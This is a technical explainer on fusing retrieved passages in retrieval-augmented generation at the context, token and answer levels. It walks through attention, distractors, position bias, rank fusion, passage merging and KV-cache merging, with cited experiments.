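# Where to Fuse Retrieved Evidence in a Language Model: Context, Token or Answer Level

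## What it means to combine retrieved evidence, and where it can happen

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model that first receives text from a search system. What a model can state without outside text is its parametric knowledge, which is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training fixes and that determine its output. This knowledge has gaps and goes out of date. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as things a model cannot answer questions about from its training alone. RAG supplies such text when someone asks, and the owner of the document collection can update it without retraining the model.

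A search system usually returns several passages, which overlap, leave things out and sometimes contradict each other. The user wants one answer, so the system has to combine them, a step researchers call fusion. Fusion can happen in the text the model reads, in the predictions it makes word by word, or among complete answers.

### How a language model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit *z*. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

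$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. The probabilities of all the tokens form the next-token distribution. After the words "The bridge opened in", a model might put 60% on "1937", 30% on "1936" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (treating a year as one token, for simplicity). The system picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*, write the probability of a whole text as the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If a model gives "opened" a probability of 50% and then gives "in" 80%, the two words together have a probability of 40%.

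Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a wrong year early in a sentence becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer.

That dependence comes from attention. At each position, the model computes a weight for every earlier token and blends in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights add up to one, so irrelevant text can take weight away from relevant text. Attention works only within a single run of the model, so two passages in the same prompt can both affect how the model processes the words that follow, but passages in separate runs cannot interact. The model stores the intermediate results of attention in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token.

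The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model accepts in one run. Wu and colleagues warn that joining too many passages can overrun the window, and that truncating the input may then cut off part of the question. Windows of 128,000 tokens or more have made this rare for a handful of short passages, but longer inputs still take more computation. In a standard transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, the computation for attention grows with the square of the input length. Three passages of 200 tokens and a question of 20 make a prompt of 620 tokens, or 384,400 pairs of tokens. Running the model separately on each passage with the question takes three runs of 220 tokens, or 145,200 pairs in total, but the model then never compares one passage with another.

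### From question to passages

Before any question arrives, software splits the documents into chunks, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other. Wu and colleagues suggest chunks of about 128 tokens for question answering and 512 for summarisation, but say no rule fits every case. When a question arrives, the same model converts it into a vector, and the retriever returns the *k* chunks with the nearest vectors. Keyword search, often with the ranking formula BM25, looks for matching terms instead, and many systems use both. A reranker, a slower model that scores each result against the question, may then reorder the list before the system keeps only the top few.

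For a question *q* and a document collection *D*, Wu and colleagues reduce the process to two lines:

$$\text{Retriever}(q, D) \to Z_q$$
$$\text{Generator}(\text{Fusion}(q, Z_q)) \to \text{answer}$$

Here *Z* with the subscript *q* is the set of retrieved passages, and the generator is the language model. In recent systems the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and how often, which Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG. Such a system may repeat both lines many times for one question, with passages to combine each time.

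### Three levels and one bridge

An invented example makes the options easier to compare. Someone asks when a certain bridge opened and how long it is, and the search system returns three passages:

- Passage 1 dates the opening to 1936 and has no length.
- Passage 2 dates the opening to 1937 and has a length of 1,280 metres.
- Passage 3 describes another bridge.

The passages give conflicting years, and only one gives a length. Passage 3 is a distractor, meaning it looks relevant but does not contain the answer.

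Context-level fusion puts the text of all three passages and the question into one prompt, and the model writes one answer. When it writes the year, it can attend to both 1936 and 1937, so it can choose one or mention the disagreement. It can also include the length from Passage 2 in the same sentence. But the prompt also contains the length of the other bridge, and only the model's interpretation of the passages keeps that length out of the answer.

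Token-level fusion merges predictions. The system runs the model once for each passage, and each run produces its own next-token distribution. A rule combines the three distributions into one, and the system picks a token from it, appends that token to all three runs, and repeats the process. When the answer reaches the year, the run with Passage 1 favours 1936 and the run with Passage 2 favours 1937. When it reaches the length, only the run with Passage 2 has relevant evidence. The run with Passage 1 relies on parametric knowledge, and the run with Passage 3 may favour the length of the wrong bridge. Other versions compare a run that includes the passages with one that leaves them out.

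Answer-level fusion merges finished text. The model writes a complete answer or summary for each passage or group of passages. One answer might be "1936, length unknown", another might be "1937, 1,280 metres", and for Passage 3 the model might report that the passage does not help. Then a vote, a score or another call to a language model selects one answer or produces a combined version. In this example, a vote on the year would end in a tie.

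### Where the three weaknesses come from

Each level has a standard criticism. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026) make all three criticisms in one related-work paragraph of *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which introduces the GuarantRAG system. They write that context-level fusion "often leads to information overload", that token-level fusion "frequently sacrifices narrative coherence", and that answer-level fusion "typically operates at coarse granularity".

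The bridge example illustrates all three complaints. An overloaded model might copy the length of the bridge in Passage 3. An incoherent answer might begin a sentence about construction in 1936 and end it with a ceremony in 1937, because different runs determined different tokens. With coarse granularity, a system that chooses between whole answers cannot take the year from one and the length from another.

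The paragraph contains no measurements. It relies on eight citations to give background for a new method, so the cited works matter.

For context-level fusion, Zhao and colleagues cite *Open Domain Question Answering Using Early Fusion of Knowledge Bases and Text* (Sun, Dhingra and colleagues, 2018). Sun and colleagues trained a graph neural network rather than putting passages into a prompt. The network passes information along the links between facts from a knowledge base (a structured collection of facts) and sentences from Wikipedia, and marks entities in the graph as answers. They compared this "early fusion" with "late fusion", in which separate models for text and for the knowledge base score the answers and a weighted sum combines the scores. Early fusion put a correct answer first more often in all eight settings that mixed the two sources. For example, with half of the knowledge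 base available on the WebQuestionsSP questions, it did so for 49.9% of questions, against 46.2% for late fusion.

The closest thing to overload in their results was the drop in an older memory-network model's score on the same questions, from 46.7% to 40.5%, when text was added to a complete knowledge base. The graph network's score rose slightly with the same addition, from 66.7% to 67.8%. Neither was a modern language model, so the result is little evidence about prompts today. Judging by their titles, the other two context-level citations, Deng and colleagues (2020) and Wang and colleagues (2023), are about answer summarisation and commonsense question answering.

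The token-level citations fit the label even less well. *Grow-and-Clip* (Chen, Xiao and Liu, 2022) trims a passage down to the words that explain an existing answer. It works on tokens by choosing which words to keep, and it never merges predictions while a model writes. Chen and colleagues also report that the trimmed evidence has human-like readability, which hardly supports a charge of incoherence.

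Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2024), in *Sponsored Question Answering*, study auctions for advertisements inside answers. One of their options does mix next-token distributions, one from a model answering the question and one from a model writing the advertisement:

$$\lambda\, p(t \mid \theta^{org}, x) + (1-\lambda)\, p(t \mid \theta^{ad}, x)$$

The weight λ sets how much the answer counts relative to the advertisement. Mordo and colleagues caution that mixing at the token level comes with "no guarantee" about the quality of the result. This is the closest any of these works comes to the coherence claim, and the paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

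One work cited for answer-level fusion, *RAGProbe* (Sivasothy, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), presents a tool that generates test questions for RAG systems but does not merge answers. Its results do suggest that the bridge question is a hard type of question. Across five open-source systems, prompts that combined several questions had the highest failure rates, reaching 91% when the answers lay in different documents. The two remaining citations concern RAG-Fusion, whose name could be confused with any of the three levels.

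### Merging rankings is a different operation

RAG-Fusion combines the results of several searches. Rackauckas (2024) describes a version built for Infineon, a semiconductor manufacturer. A language model rewrites the user's question into several new queries, the system searches with each, and a formula merges the ranked lists into one. The model then receives the merged list in a single prompt, along with the original and generated queries, and writes one answer.

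The formula is reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack and colleagues introduced in 2009, and *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026) describes it as a way of combining ranked retrieval outputs. Each passage *d* collects a score from every list *r* in the set of lists *R*:

$$RRF(d) = \sum_{r \in R} \frac{1}{k + \text{rank}_r(d)}$$

*Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026) gives *k* = 60 as the industry standard. Suppose that a search for the bridge's opening year ranks the passages 1, 2, 3, and a search for its length ranks them 2, 3, 1. The scores come out as follows:

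| Passage | Rank for "opening year" | Rank for "length" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.03227 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.03252 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.03200 |

Passage 2 moves to the top, which is useful, and a system that keeps only two passages would drop the distractor. But the formula uses only positions in lists, so it does not compare 1936 with 1937, and both years go on to the model. Rank fusion determines which passages reach the model and in what order. The system still has to fuse the evidence at one of the three levels, which in RAG-Fusion is the context level.

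Rackauckas judged the answers by hand and found them accurate and comprehensive, though some strayed off topic when the generated queries drifted from the question. Over ten runs of one query, RAG-Fusion took 34.62 seconds on average, against 19.52 for ordinary RAG. Rackauckas attributes most of the delay to the final model call, which has more text to process. In the follow-up *Evaluating RAG-Fusion with RAGElo*, Rackauckas, Câmara and Zavrel (2024) again put the fused passages into one prompt. Experts rated RAG-Fusion's answers more complete but less precise than those of ordinary RAG. Both systems write one answer from one prompt, so the result cannot show whether merging separate answers is too coarse.

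The extra documents that fusion finds do not always reach the model. Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, tested the technique at Dell Technologies on 115 synthetic support questions. Fusion found more candidate documents, but most of the gain disappeared once the system reranked the list and cut it to ten entries. The share of questions with a correct article among those ten fell from 51% to 48% in several configurations.

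Overload, incoherence and coarseness may still be real problems. We might expect them because attention has to spread over more text, or because one sentence has to combine several sources. But these citations support them only as hypotheses to test. The GuarantRAG paper's experiments, which include coherence scores and a comparison of fusion methods, are better evidence than its related-work paragraph.

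### A second classification

Wu and colleagues sort fusion methods differently, by the part of the model that the retrieved information enters. Their four classes overlap with the three levels only in part:

| Class in Wu and colleagues | What receives the evidence | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Query-based | The model's input, as joined text or as separately encoded passages | Context |
| Logits-based | The scores for the next token | Token |
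| Latent | The hidden states, the vectors a model computes between input and output | No exact match |
| Parametric | The model's weights | None |
| No class | Finished answers | Answer |

Latent fusion is hard to assign to one of the three levels. A model that attends to stored representations of passages while it writes resembles one that reads them in a prompt, but the passages never enter the prompt. GuarantRAG's developers describe its method as token-level, but it adds evidence to a hidden state just before the model computes its next-token distribution, so it would count as latent fusion under Wu and colleagues' scheme. Parametric fusion, which converts documents into small temporary changes to the model's weights, falls outside the three levels.

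Where a method fuses evidence also affects who can use it. Joining the retrieved text works with any model, including one available only through an online interface. Logits-based fusion needs access to the model's token scores, and latent and parametric fusion need access to its internals.

### True answers and supported answers

Factual accuracy and faithfulness are easy to confuse. An answer is accurate if it is true, which researchers usually check against a reference answer. It is faithful if the retrieved passages support it, even if those passages are wrong. If the bridge opened in 1937, the answer "1936" is faithful to Passage 1 but false. A model that received only Passage 1 and answered "1937" from parametric knowledge would be accurate but unfaithful.

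Parametric knowledge can also fill a gap less helpfully. An engineer asked the Infineon chatbot about connecting a microphone to a particular microcontroller, but the product documents did not cover this. The chatbot gave six steps. Five were mostly general guidance, and one matched the expert's solution.

Metric names do not always distinguish the two ideas. Rackauckas and colleagues had a language model judge the "accuracy" of answers, but the instruction asked whether an answer was "factually correct, based on the documents provided", which tests faithfulness. The difference matters little when the documents are a manufacturer's own product guide, because the answer they support is nearly always true. But a judge following the same instruction with Passages 1 and 2 could accept either year.

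## Context-level fusion: all passages in one prompt

Most RAG systems combine passages by joining their text in one prompt, which Tang and colleagues call the default. This takes the least engineering of the three levels because the model weighs the passages through attention, so the developer doesn't have to write a rule for weighing them.

### From a ranked list to one answer

The system takes the top *k* passages from the retriever, puts them in some order, usually numbers them or adds their titles, and writes a prompt with the passages, the question and a short instruction. The model then writes a single answer *y*. In the notation of Ko, Jiang and Cheng (2025), in *Beyond Independent Passages*, the probability of that answer is, as for any text, the product of the probabilities of its *n* tokens:

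$$p(y \mid q, d_1, \dots, d_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid d_1, \dots, d_k, q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here *q* is the question and each *d* is a passage. Every token of the answer depends on all the passages, so the model can compare them. Suppose someone asks where the designer of a bridge was born. One passage names the designer, and another gives the designer's birthplace without mentioning the bridge. Neither passage alone answers the question, but a model that reads both can connect them.

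Attention covers only earlier tokens, so a word in Passage 2 can draw on Passage 1, but not the other way round. If the question comes last, both the question and the answer can draw on every passage. Experiments in *Lost in the Noise* (2026) favour this order. Performance dropped most when irrelevant chat history followed the question, because the models tended to answer the last message instead.

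### What joint reading costs

Suppose the retriever returns 20 passages of 500 tokens each. In one prompt, they make 10,000 tokens, so attention covers 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs of tokens. If the model reads each passage separately, attention covers only 20 × 500 × 500 = 5 million pairs. In general, *k* passages of *L* tokens need *k*²*L*² pairs together and *kL*² pairs apart, so reading them together takes *k* times as much attention computation. (Backward-only attention computes about half of the pairs in each case.) The additional 95 million pairs link tokens in different passages. They let the model compare passages, but the system computes them even when most of the passages are irrelevant.

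Total computation differs by less than a factor of 20, because other parts of the model grow only in proportion to length. The gap widens with longer lists, though. Two hundred passages need 10 billion token pairs in one prompt, compared with 50 million in separate prompts.

Retrieved passages totaling 10,000 tokens would have overflowed the first version of GPT-4, which had a window of 8,000. According to *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepts up to 1.05 million tokens, so the same passages fill about 1% of its window. The paper treats long prompts as a trade-off between accuracy and cost, and the rest of this section covers accuracy.

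### Four things called overload

"Information overload" could refer to the length of the prompt, to distractors in it, to the position of the useful passage or to repetition. The softmax function shows why they need separate tests. If the evidence has attention score *s*\* and every other token *j* has score *s* with the subscript *j*, the weight on the evidence is:

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

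In an invented example, the evidence scores 12 points above each of 10,000 filler tokens. If the evidence's term in the softmax denominator is scaled to 1, each filler token adds about 0.000006 and all of them together add 0.06, so the evidence keeps 94% of the attention. If the prompt also contains five tokens that score only one point below the evidence, each adds 0.37, and the weight on the evidence falls to 34%.

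A longer context adds many small terms to the formula, while a few distractors can add large ones. Position doesn't appear in the formula. A second copy of the right answer would take attention from the first, but this would do no harm because both give the same year.

### Total length

The phrase "context rot" became common after Chroma, a company that builds retrieval software, published the report *Context Rot* (2025). Chroma's researchers hid one sentence in a long text and asked 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, a question that only this sentence answered. They kept the question and the sentence fixed and varied the length of the surrounding text in eight steps. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence were less similar.

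Chroma concluded that input length itself was the cause, but one set of questions was about writing advice, a common theme in the essays used as filler. The researchers checked that the essays did not answer the question, but longer inputs could still contain more text on the same subject.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the effect of prompt length from that of competing statements. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Keeping length and position fixed, Liu surrounded the statement with either neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or statements of the same form about other nouns, sometimes including a different code for the river. With neutral text, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 96% to 100% from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With competing statements,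 it scored 11% to 21%.

Nearly all of the loss came from statements that contradicted the evidence, which a later section covers. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens with no contradiction, accuracy across five models was 97% to 100%, even though the prompts were full of statements in the same format. Liu also measured attention directly and found that the weight left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while the logarithm of prompt length explained 2% to 8%.

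Du and colleagues (2025) had earlier concluded the opposite, that length alone does harm, because accuracy fell even when they hid the filler from the model's attention but kept the position numbers running as if it were there. Liu repeated the procedure and accuracy also fell, by 11 to 18 points on a multiple-choice exam with 30,000 hidden tokens. On the code-finding task, however, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Models are not trained on long gaps in the position numbers, so hiding text is a poor substitute for adding it.

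Some kinds of added length can lower scores, as when padding the exam questions with blank space cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59.1% to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens. The retrieval results come from one artificial task and from models with at most 3 billion parameters.

Larger models handle simple lookups at much greater lengths. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) planted two linked facts among thousands of unrelated ones and asked a question that needed both, running 100 trials at each length. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash answered at least 98% correctly at every length from 10,000 to 1 million characters (roughly 200,000 tokens). The filler was designed to be easy to tell apart from the planted facts.

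*GraphNIAH* (2026) tests newer models on a harder task, reasoning over real-world graphs. As the context grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6-Luna's score stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini-3.8-Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, but the drop was not statistically significant. GPT-5.6-Luna did no better at 200,000 tokens, so the roughly 700,000 additional tokens don't explain its low scores.

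Task difficulty now seems to matter more than context length. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, a standard long-context test, as largely saturated for frontier models, though the newer OOLONG is not. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models such as GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on several baseline tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their scores dropped sharply when the tasks became harder at the same length.

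### Distractors

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (July 2026) put a whole document collection into the prompt and asked the model to name the document that answered a query. Gemini-3-Flash put the right document first for 95.0% of queries with 500 documents and for 16.2% with 10,000 (about a million tokens), which looks like a severe length effect.

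Much of Gemini's fall probably comes from the look-alikes, because the collection became harder as well as longer. The full set held the correct documents for 400 queries and 24 hard look-alikes for each query. The smaller sets kept all the correct documents and filled the remaining places at random. At 500 documents, the prompt therefore contained an average of about 0.25 of a query's own look-alikes, compared with all 24 at 10,000. Ordinary vector search also fell from 95.5% to 20.2% on the same sets, even though its embedding model scores each document separately and never reads a long prompt.

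Gollapudi and colleagues found that attention to the correct document was diluted as the number of documents grew in their own 0.6-billion-parameter model, which encodes documents in separate blocks. The share of one late layer's attention output that came from the correct document fell from 91% with 500 documents to 1% with 10,000. The size of the output shrank by only about a third, so the layer was still passing on plenty of information, but nearly all of it came from the wrong documents. When the model used its own attention scores to keep only 256 documents for the later layers, its success rate at 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 18.8%.

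To study distractors at a fixed length, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, built prompts of 128,000 tokens around one passage that held the answer. The rest was a mixture of hard distractors, which keyword search had found for the same question but which did not contain the answer, and weaker filler, such as a repeated sentence about grass and sky. They varied the share of hard distractors from 0% to 100% on four question sets, with 200 questions per setting, and calculated how much of the total damage the first tenth did:

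$$D = \frac{A_{0} - A_{10}}{A_{0} - A_{100}}$$

*A* is accuracy, and its subscript is the percentage of hard distractors. If each distractor reduced accuracy equally, *D* would be 0.1. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, *D* was 0.58, so more than half of the accuracy loss came from the first 10%.

The attention scores suggest why. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hard distractors scored only 2 to 3 points below the answer passage, and the repeated filler scored 7 to 10 points below it. The average gap between the two was 5.83. Because softmax is exponential, one hard token counts for about *e* to the power 5.83, or 340, filler tokens. When hard distractors make up a tenth of the text, they account for about 97% of the competition for attention:

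$$\frac{0.1 \times 340}{0.1 \times 340 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.97$$

The gap also shrank as the share of distractors grew, from 8.0 points at 1% of the text to 4.1 points at 90%, so each additional distractor did less harm.

Gao and colleagues then took prompts of 131,000 tokens and removed hard distractors from one set and random passages from another. Accuracy rose by almost the same amount in both sets until about 47,000 tokens were left. The first set became more accurate than the second only near 27,000 tokens, when it had almost no hard distractors left. So removing some of the hard distractors helped mainly by shortening the prompt.

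This finding seems to conflict with Liu's, but the prompts were different. Liu's neutral filler contained nothing that resembled the evidence, while nearly every prompt in Gao's experiment contained hard distractors. Shortening such a prompt helps because it also removes distractors that compete with the evidence, so we can infer little from this about how much a long prompt of clean text hurts performance.

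The largest model in Gao's study has 80 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about frontier models. Chroma tested the leading models of mid-2025 and found that a single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the distractors included advice from a professor and from a high school classmate. The loss of accuracy grew as the input got longer. When they failed, Claude models more often replied that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

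### Position in the prompt

The best-known evidence for overload is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which found that models answered best when the useful document came first or last among those in the prompt, and worst when it was in the middle. A RAG system could therefore fail to use a correct passage because the retriever had ranked it in the middle.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated that set-up with recent models. Each prompt had 20 documents, one of which held the answer, and they placed it first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. They used 500 questions per language and reported the difference between a model's best and worst position:

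| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

A spread of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, and some spread would appear by chance even with no bias. GPT-5.2 now has hardly any trouble with passages in the middle of the prompt, but small models still do, and so does DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. The position of the correct option can also sway a model on multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this bias, and that models trained to reason at length before answering were almost free of it.

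In other tests, too, the effect of position varied by model. Chroma tried 11 positions and found no notable difference. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), one model read 20 documents for each of 40 questions, and its accuracy depended on where the answer appeared. When the answer came first, accuracy hardly changed between 10 and 30 documents, so position mattered more than the number of documents for that model.

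Training can also flatten the curve. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) puts the answer document in a random slot among 20 and shuffles the other documents. It then trains the model to produce the answer that the same model gives when it reads the answer document alone. This requires a label for the right document but no reference answers. The method flattened the curve in six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

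### Redundancy

Passages can also repeat each other. Suppose the first five results for the bridge question all give the opening year and the sixth gives the length. A system that keeps five passages will include the year five times and leave out the length. Ko and colleagues make this argument about large web collections, where the top results are often near-copies.

AdaPCR looks for passages that complement each other. It retrieves five candidates, appends each one to the question, and searches again with the longer query. It then scores each passage alone and each pair, and puts the highest-scoring option in the prompt. A pair that repeats the same facts rarely scores highest, because another pair usually offers more information. Without extra training, AdaPCR beat a system that took the top two passages by 8.11 points of exact match on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and by 4.30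 points on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions.

These gains overstate the harm from redundant passages, because AdaPCR also changes the search query and can choose one passage where the other system always takes two. When both systems had rerankers trained for the task, the advantage on HotpotQA shrank to between 0.40 and 0.60 points. The answering model was also small, with 780 million parameters.

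Repetition in itself may do little harm. One of Liu's neutral fillers was a single sentence repeated over and over, and Qwen2.5-1.5B still found the evidence in at least 96% of cases. That sentence was irrelevant to the question, so the test is not quite the same as including five copies of the evidence, but it suggests that duplicates do harm by pushing out useful passages. Larger windows help with that more directly than better attention does, because five duplicates matter less when the prompt has room for 50 passages.

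### Better ranking and shorter lists

Reranking is meant to put the right passages in the few places available in the prompt. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 keyword search with a neural reranker, with Qwen3-30B answering from the top five passages in both cases. Answers were scored by F1, which measures their word overlap with the reference answers. The reranker gained 7.2 to 8.3 points over BM25 on three sets of multi-hop questions and 8.0 on questions about research papers, but only 0.7 on TriviaQA.

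A reranker scores passages one at a time, so it can fill the prompt with five relevant passages that all state the same fact. If the system cuts the list too far, it loses evidence that no model can recover. Banerjee and colleagues measured this on questions that need two to four facts from different news articles. The ten best chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but every needed fact for only 19%.

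They then compared short lists with long prompts. GPT-5 answered 60% of 50 sampled questions correctly with the ten best chunks, and 86% when the prompt held every article with a needed fact plus 20 unrelated articles. These long prompts averaged about 241,000 characters. The comparison favors them because they were certain to contain the evidence, but it does show that GPT-5 lost more from missing passages than from reading 20 extra articles.

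In a second, fairer test, each question concerned one of 11 research papers, and the model read either all 11 papers or only the paragraphs that a search retrieved from them. All five frontier models scored higher with the full papers, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opus 4.6 scored 0.697 with the full papers and 0.566 with the retrieved paragraphs. The exact margins are uncertain because the test had only 38 answerable questions. The models also refused to answer more often with the retrieved paragraphs, on 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% with the full papers.

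For a strong model, a long list of passages is therefore usually safer than a strictly filtered one, and a reranker is most useful for removing passages that closely resemble the evidence. A small model benefits more from a short list.

### Merging and rewriting passages

A system can also shorten the prompt by changing the text of the passages. MergeRAG, by Guo and colleagues, merges low-ranked passages instead of discarding them. Symmetric merging, one of its two versions, takes the two passages with the lowest relevance scores and has a language model combine them into one, keeping only what helps answer the question. The system scores the new passage and repeats the process until the text fits a budget, which was the length of five average passages in their tests.

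Asymmetric merging takes the lowest-scoring passage and looks for a better one that covers similar ground. To find it, the system measures how predictable the weak passage *c* becomes when a language model has just read a candidate host *h*:

$$L(c \mid h) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid h, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here *x*ₜ is the *t*-th of the passage's *n* tokens. A low value means the host already contains most of the weak passage's content. The language model then adds any new and relevant details to the host.

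Merging one pair at a time would be slow and would rewrite some text many times over, so MergeRAG merges many pairs at once. Going from 20 passages to five takes 15 merges, which fit into two rounds (20 to 10, then 10 to 5). This made the process up to 2.26 times as fast. The F1 scores below also include RAPTOR, a system that builds a tree of summaries before any question arrives:

| Question set | BM25, top 5 | Reranker, top 5 | RAPTOR | MergeRAG, symmetric | MergeRAG, asymmetric |
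|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMQA (multi-hop) | 35.1 | 42.3 | 45.2 | 52.3 | 56.0 |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 46.7 | 55.0 | 48.9 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop) | 16.5 | 23.8 | 20.2 | 35.5 | 35.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 44.9 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 44.9 | 44.7 |
| QASPER (research papers) | 23.0 | 31.0 | 30.9 | 38.4 | 36.2 |

The headline gain of 13.7 points is over the reranker on 2WikiMQA. The gain over RAPTOR, which did better than the reranker there, is 10.8 points. On HotpotQA, merging did no better than reranking, and on TriviaQA it did slightly worse. The large gains came on two of the multi-hop sets, where a needed fact is likely to be far down the list. Shortening alone did not produce them, since RECOMP, which compresses the retrieved text into a summary, scored below the reranker on all five sets.

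MergeRAG is close to answer-level fusion because the model first writes a question-focused digest of each pair of passages. It still counts as context-level fusion because the model then generates the answer in a single run from all the digests together.

*CoCR-RAG* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each passage instead of merging pairs. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of its concepts, in a notation called Abstract Meaning Representation. The system keeps the concepts, such as names, dates and actions, and drops the links between them. LLaMA-2-13B then writes short sentences that contain all the concepts and as little else as possible. The answering model reads these sentences in place of the original passages.

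Shi and colleagues tested 12 answering models on two sets of questions about entities, with one to eight passages per question. The accuracies here are averages over that range, calculated by dividing the reported area under the accuracy curve by seven, the width of the range. Rewriting the passages with concept graphs raised accuracy for every model on both sets. The largest gain was for LLaMA-2-7B on PopQA, from about 73.7% to 85.0%, and the smallest gains were about two points. LLMLingua, a simpler tool that deletes predictable words, brought LLaMA-2-7B to 83.6% on the same questions, so most of its gain did not depend on the concept graphs. Plain summaries lowered its accuracy to 57.8%.

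All 12 models are old and have at most 13 billion parameters. The tests used only questions whose passages all contained the right answer, so the passages included padding but no real distractors. Few questions had as many as eight such passages, and on PopQA only 37 did. It is unclear whether rewriting would help a frontier model that already reads long prompts well.

Both methods carry a risk that plain joining avoids, because the answering model does not receive the original passages. If a merge keeps 1936 and drops 1937, the final answer cannot mention the disagreement. If the merge invents a detail, the answering model cannot check it against the originals.

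## Encoding passages separately and reading them together

Most of the attention computation in a long prompt goes into comparing passages with one another. A system can skip that work, without shortening or rewriting the text, by running each passage through the model separately and having the model combine the results when it writes the answer. These designs fall between context-level and token-level fusion because the model processes each passage alone but still produces a single next-token distribution from all of them.

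### Fusion-in-Decoder

Izacard and Grave introduced the best-known early design, Fusion-in-Decoder, in 2020. They built it on T5, which has an encoder that produces a vector for each input token and a decoder that attends to those vectors as it writes the output. Fusion-in-Decoder runs the encoder separately on each passage paired with the question, then joins all the resulting vectors into one list. The decoder attends to the whole list for every token it writes.

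Encoding 100 passages of equal length separately takes about a hundredth of the attention computation of encoding them together. Only the decoder reads the passages together. In the earlier example of the bridge designer's birthplace, the encoder can't mark the birthplace as relevant because the passage that gives it doesn't mention the bridge, so the decoder has to connect the two.

The encoder's vectors depend on the question, so the system must recompute them for every question. Nearly all current language models also lack a separate encoder. KV-cache merging applies the idea to these models and lets the system process the passages in advance.

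### Merging stored caches

At each layer, a model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. It compares a new token with the earlier keys to set the attention weights, then uses those weights to blend the values. The KV cache stores these keys and values, which depend only on the token and the text before it. A system can therefore reuse the cache whenever a new prompt begins with exactly the same text. This reuse, called prefix caching, doesn't change the answer. It rarely helps with retrieved passages, though, because ten passages can appear in 3,628,800 different orders.

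In KV-cache merging, the system runs the model on each passage alone before any question arrives and saves the keys and values as a cache. When a question arrives, it loads the caches of the retrieved passages and joins them. Most models encode a token's position by rotating its key, so the system also rotates each key to match its new place in the prompt. Then it runs only the question through the model. The question's tokens attend to all the passages, and the model writes the answer.

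Reading the 20 passages of 500 tokens from the previous section together means comparing about 100 million token pairs. With stored caches, a 20-token question needs about 200,000. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache*, found that reading the prompt took 95.5% of the total time on MuSiQue questions, whose answers are a few tokens long. Merged caches cut the time to the first answer token by a factor of 5.2 to 9.4 on prompts of 27,000 tokens.

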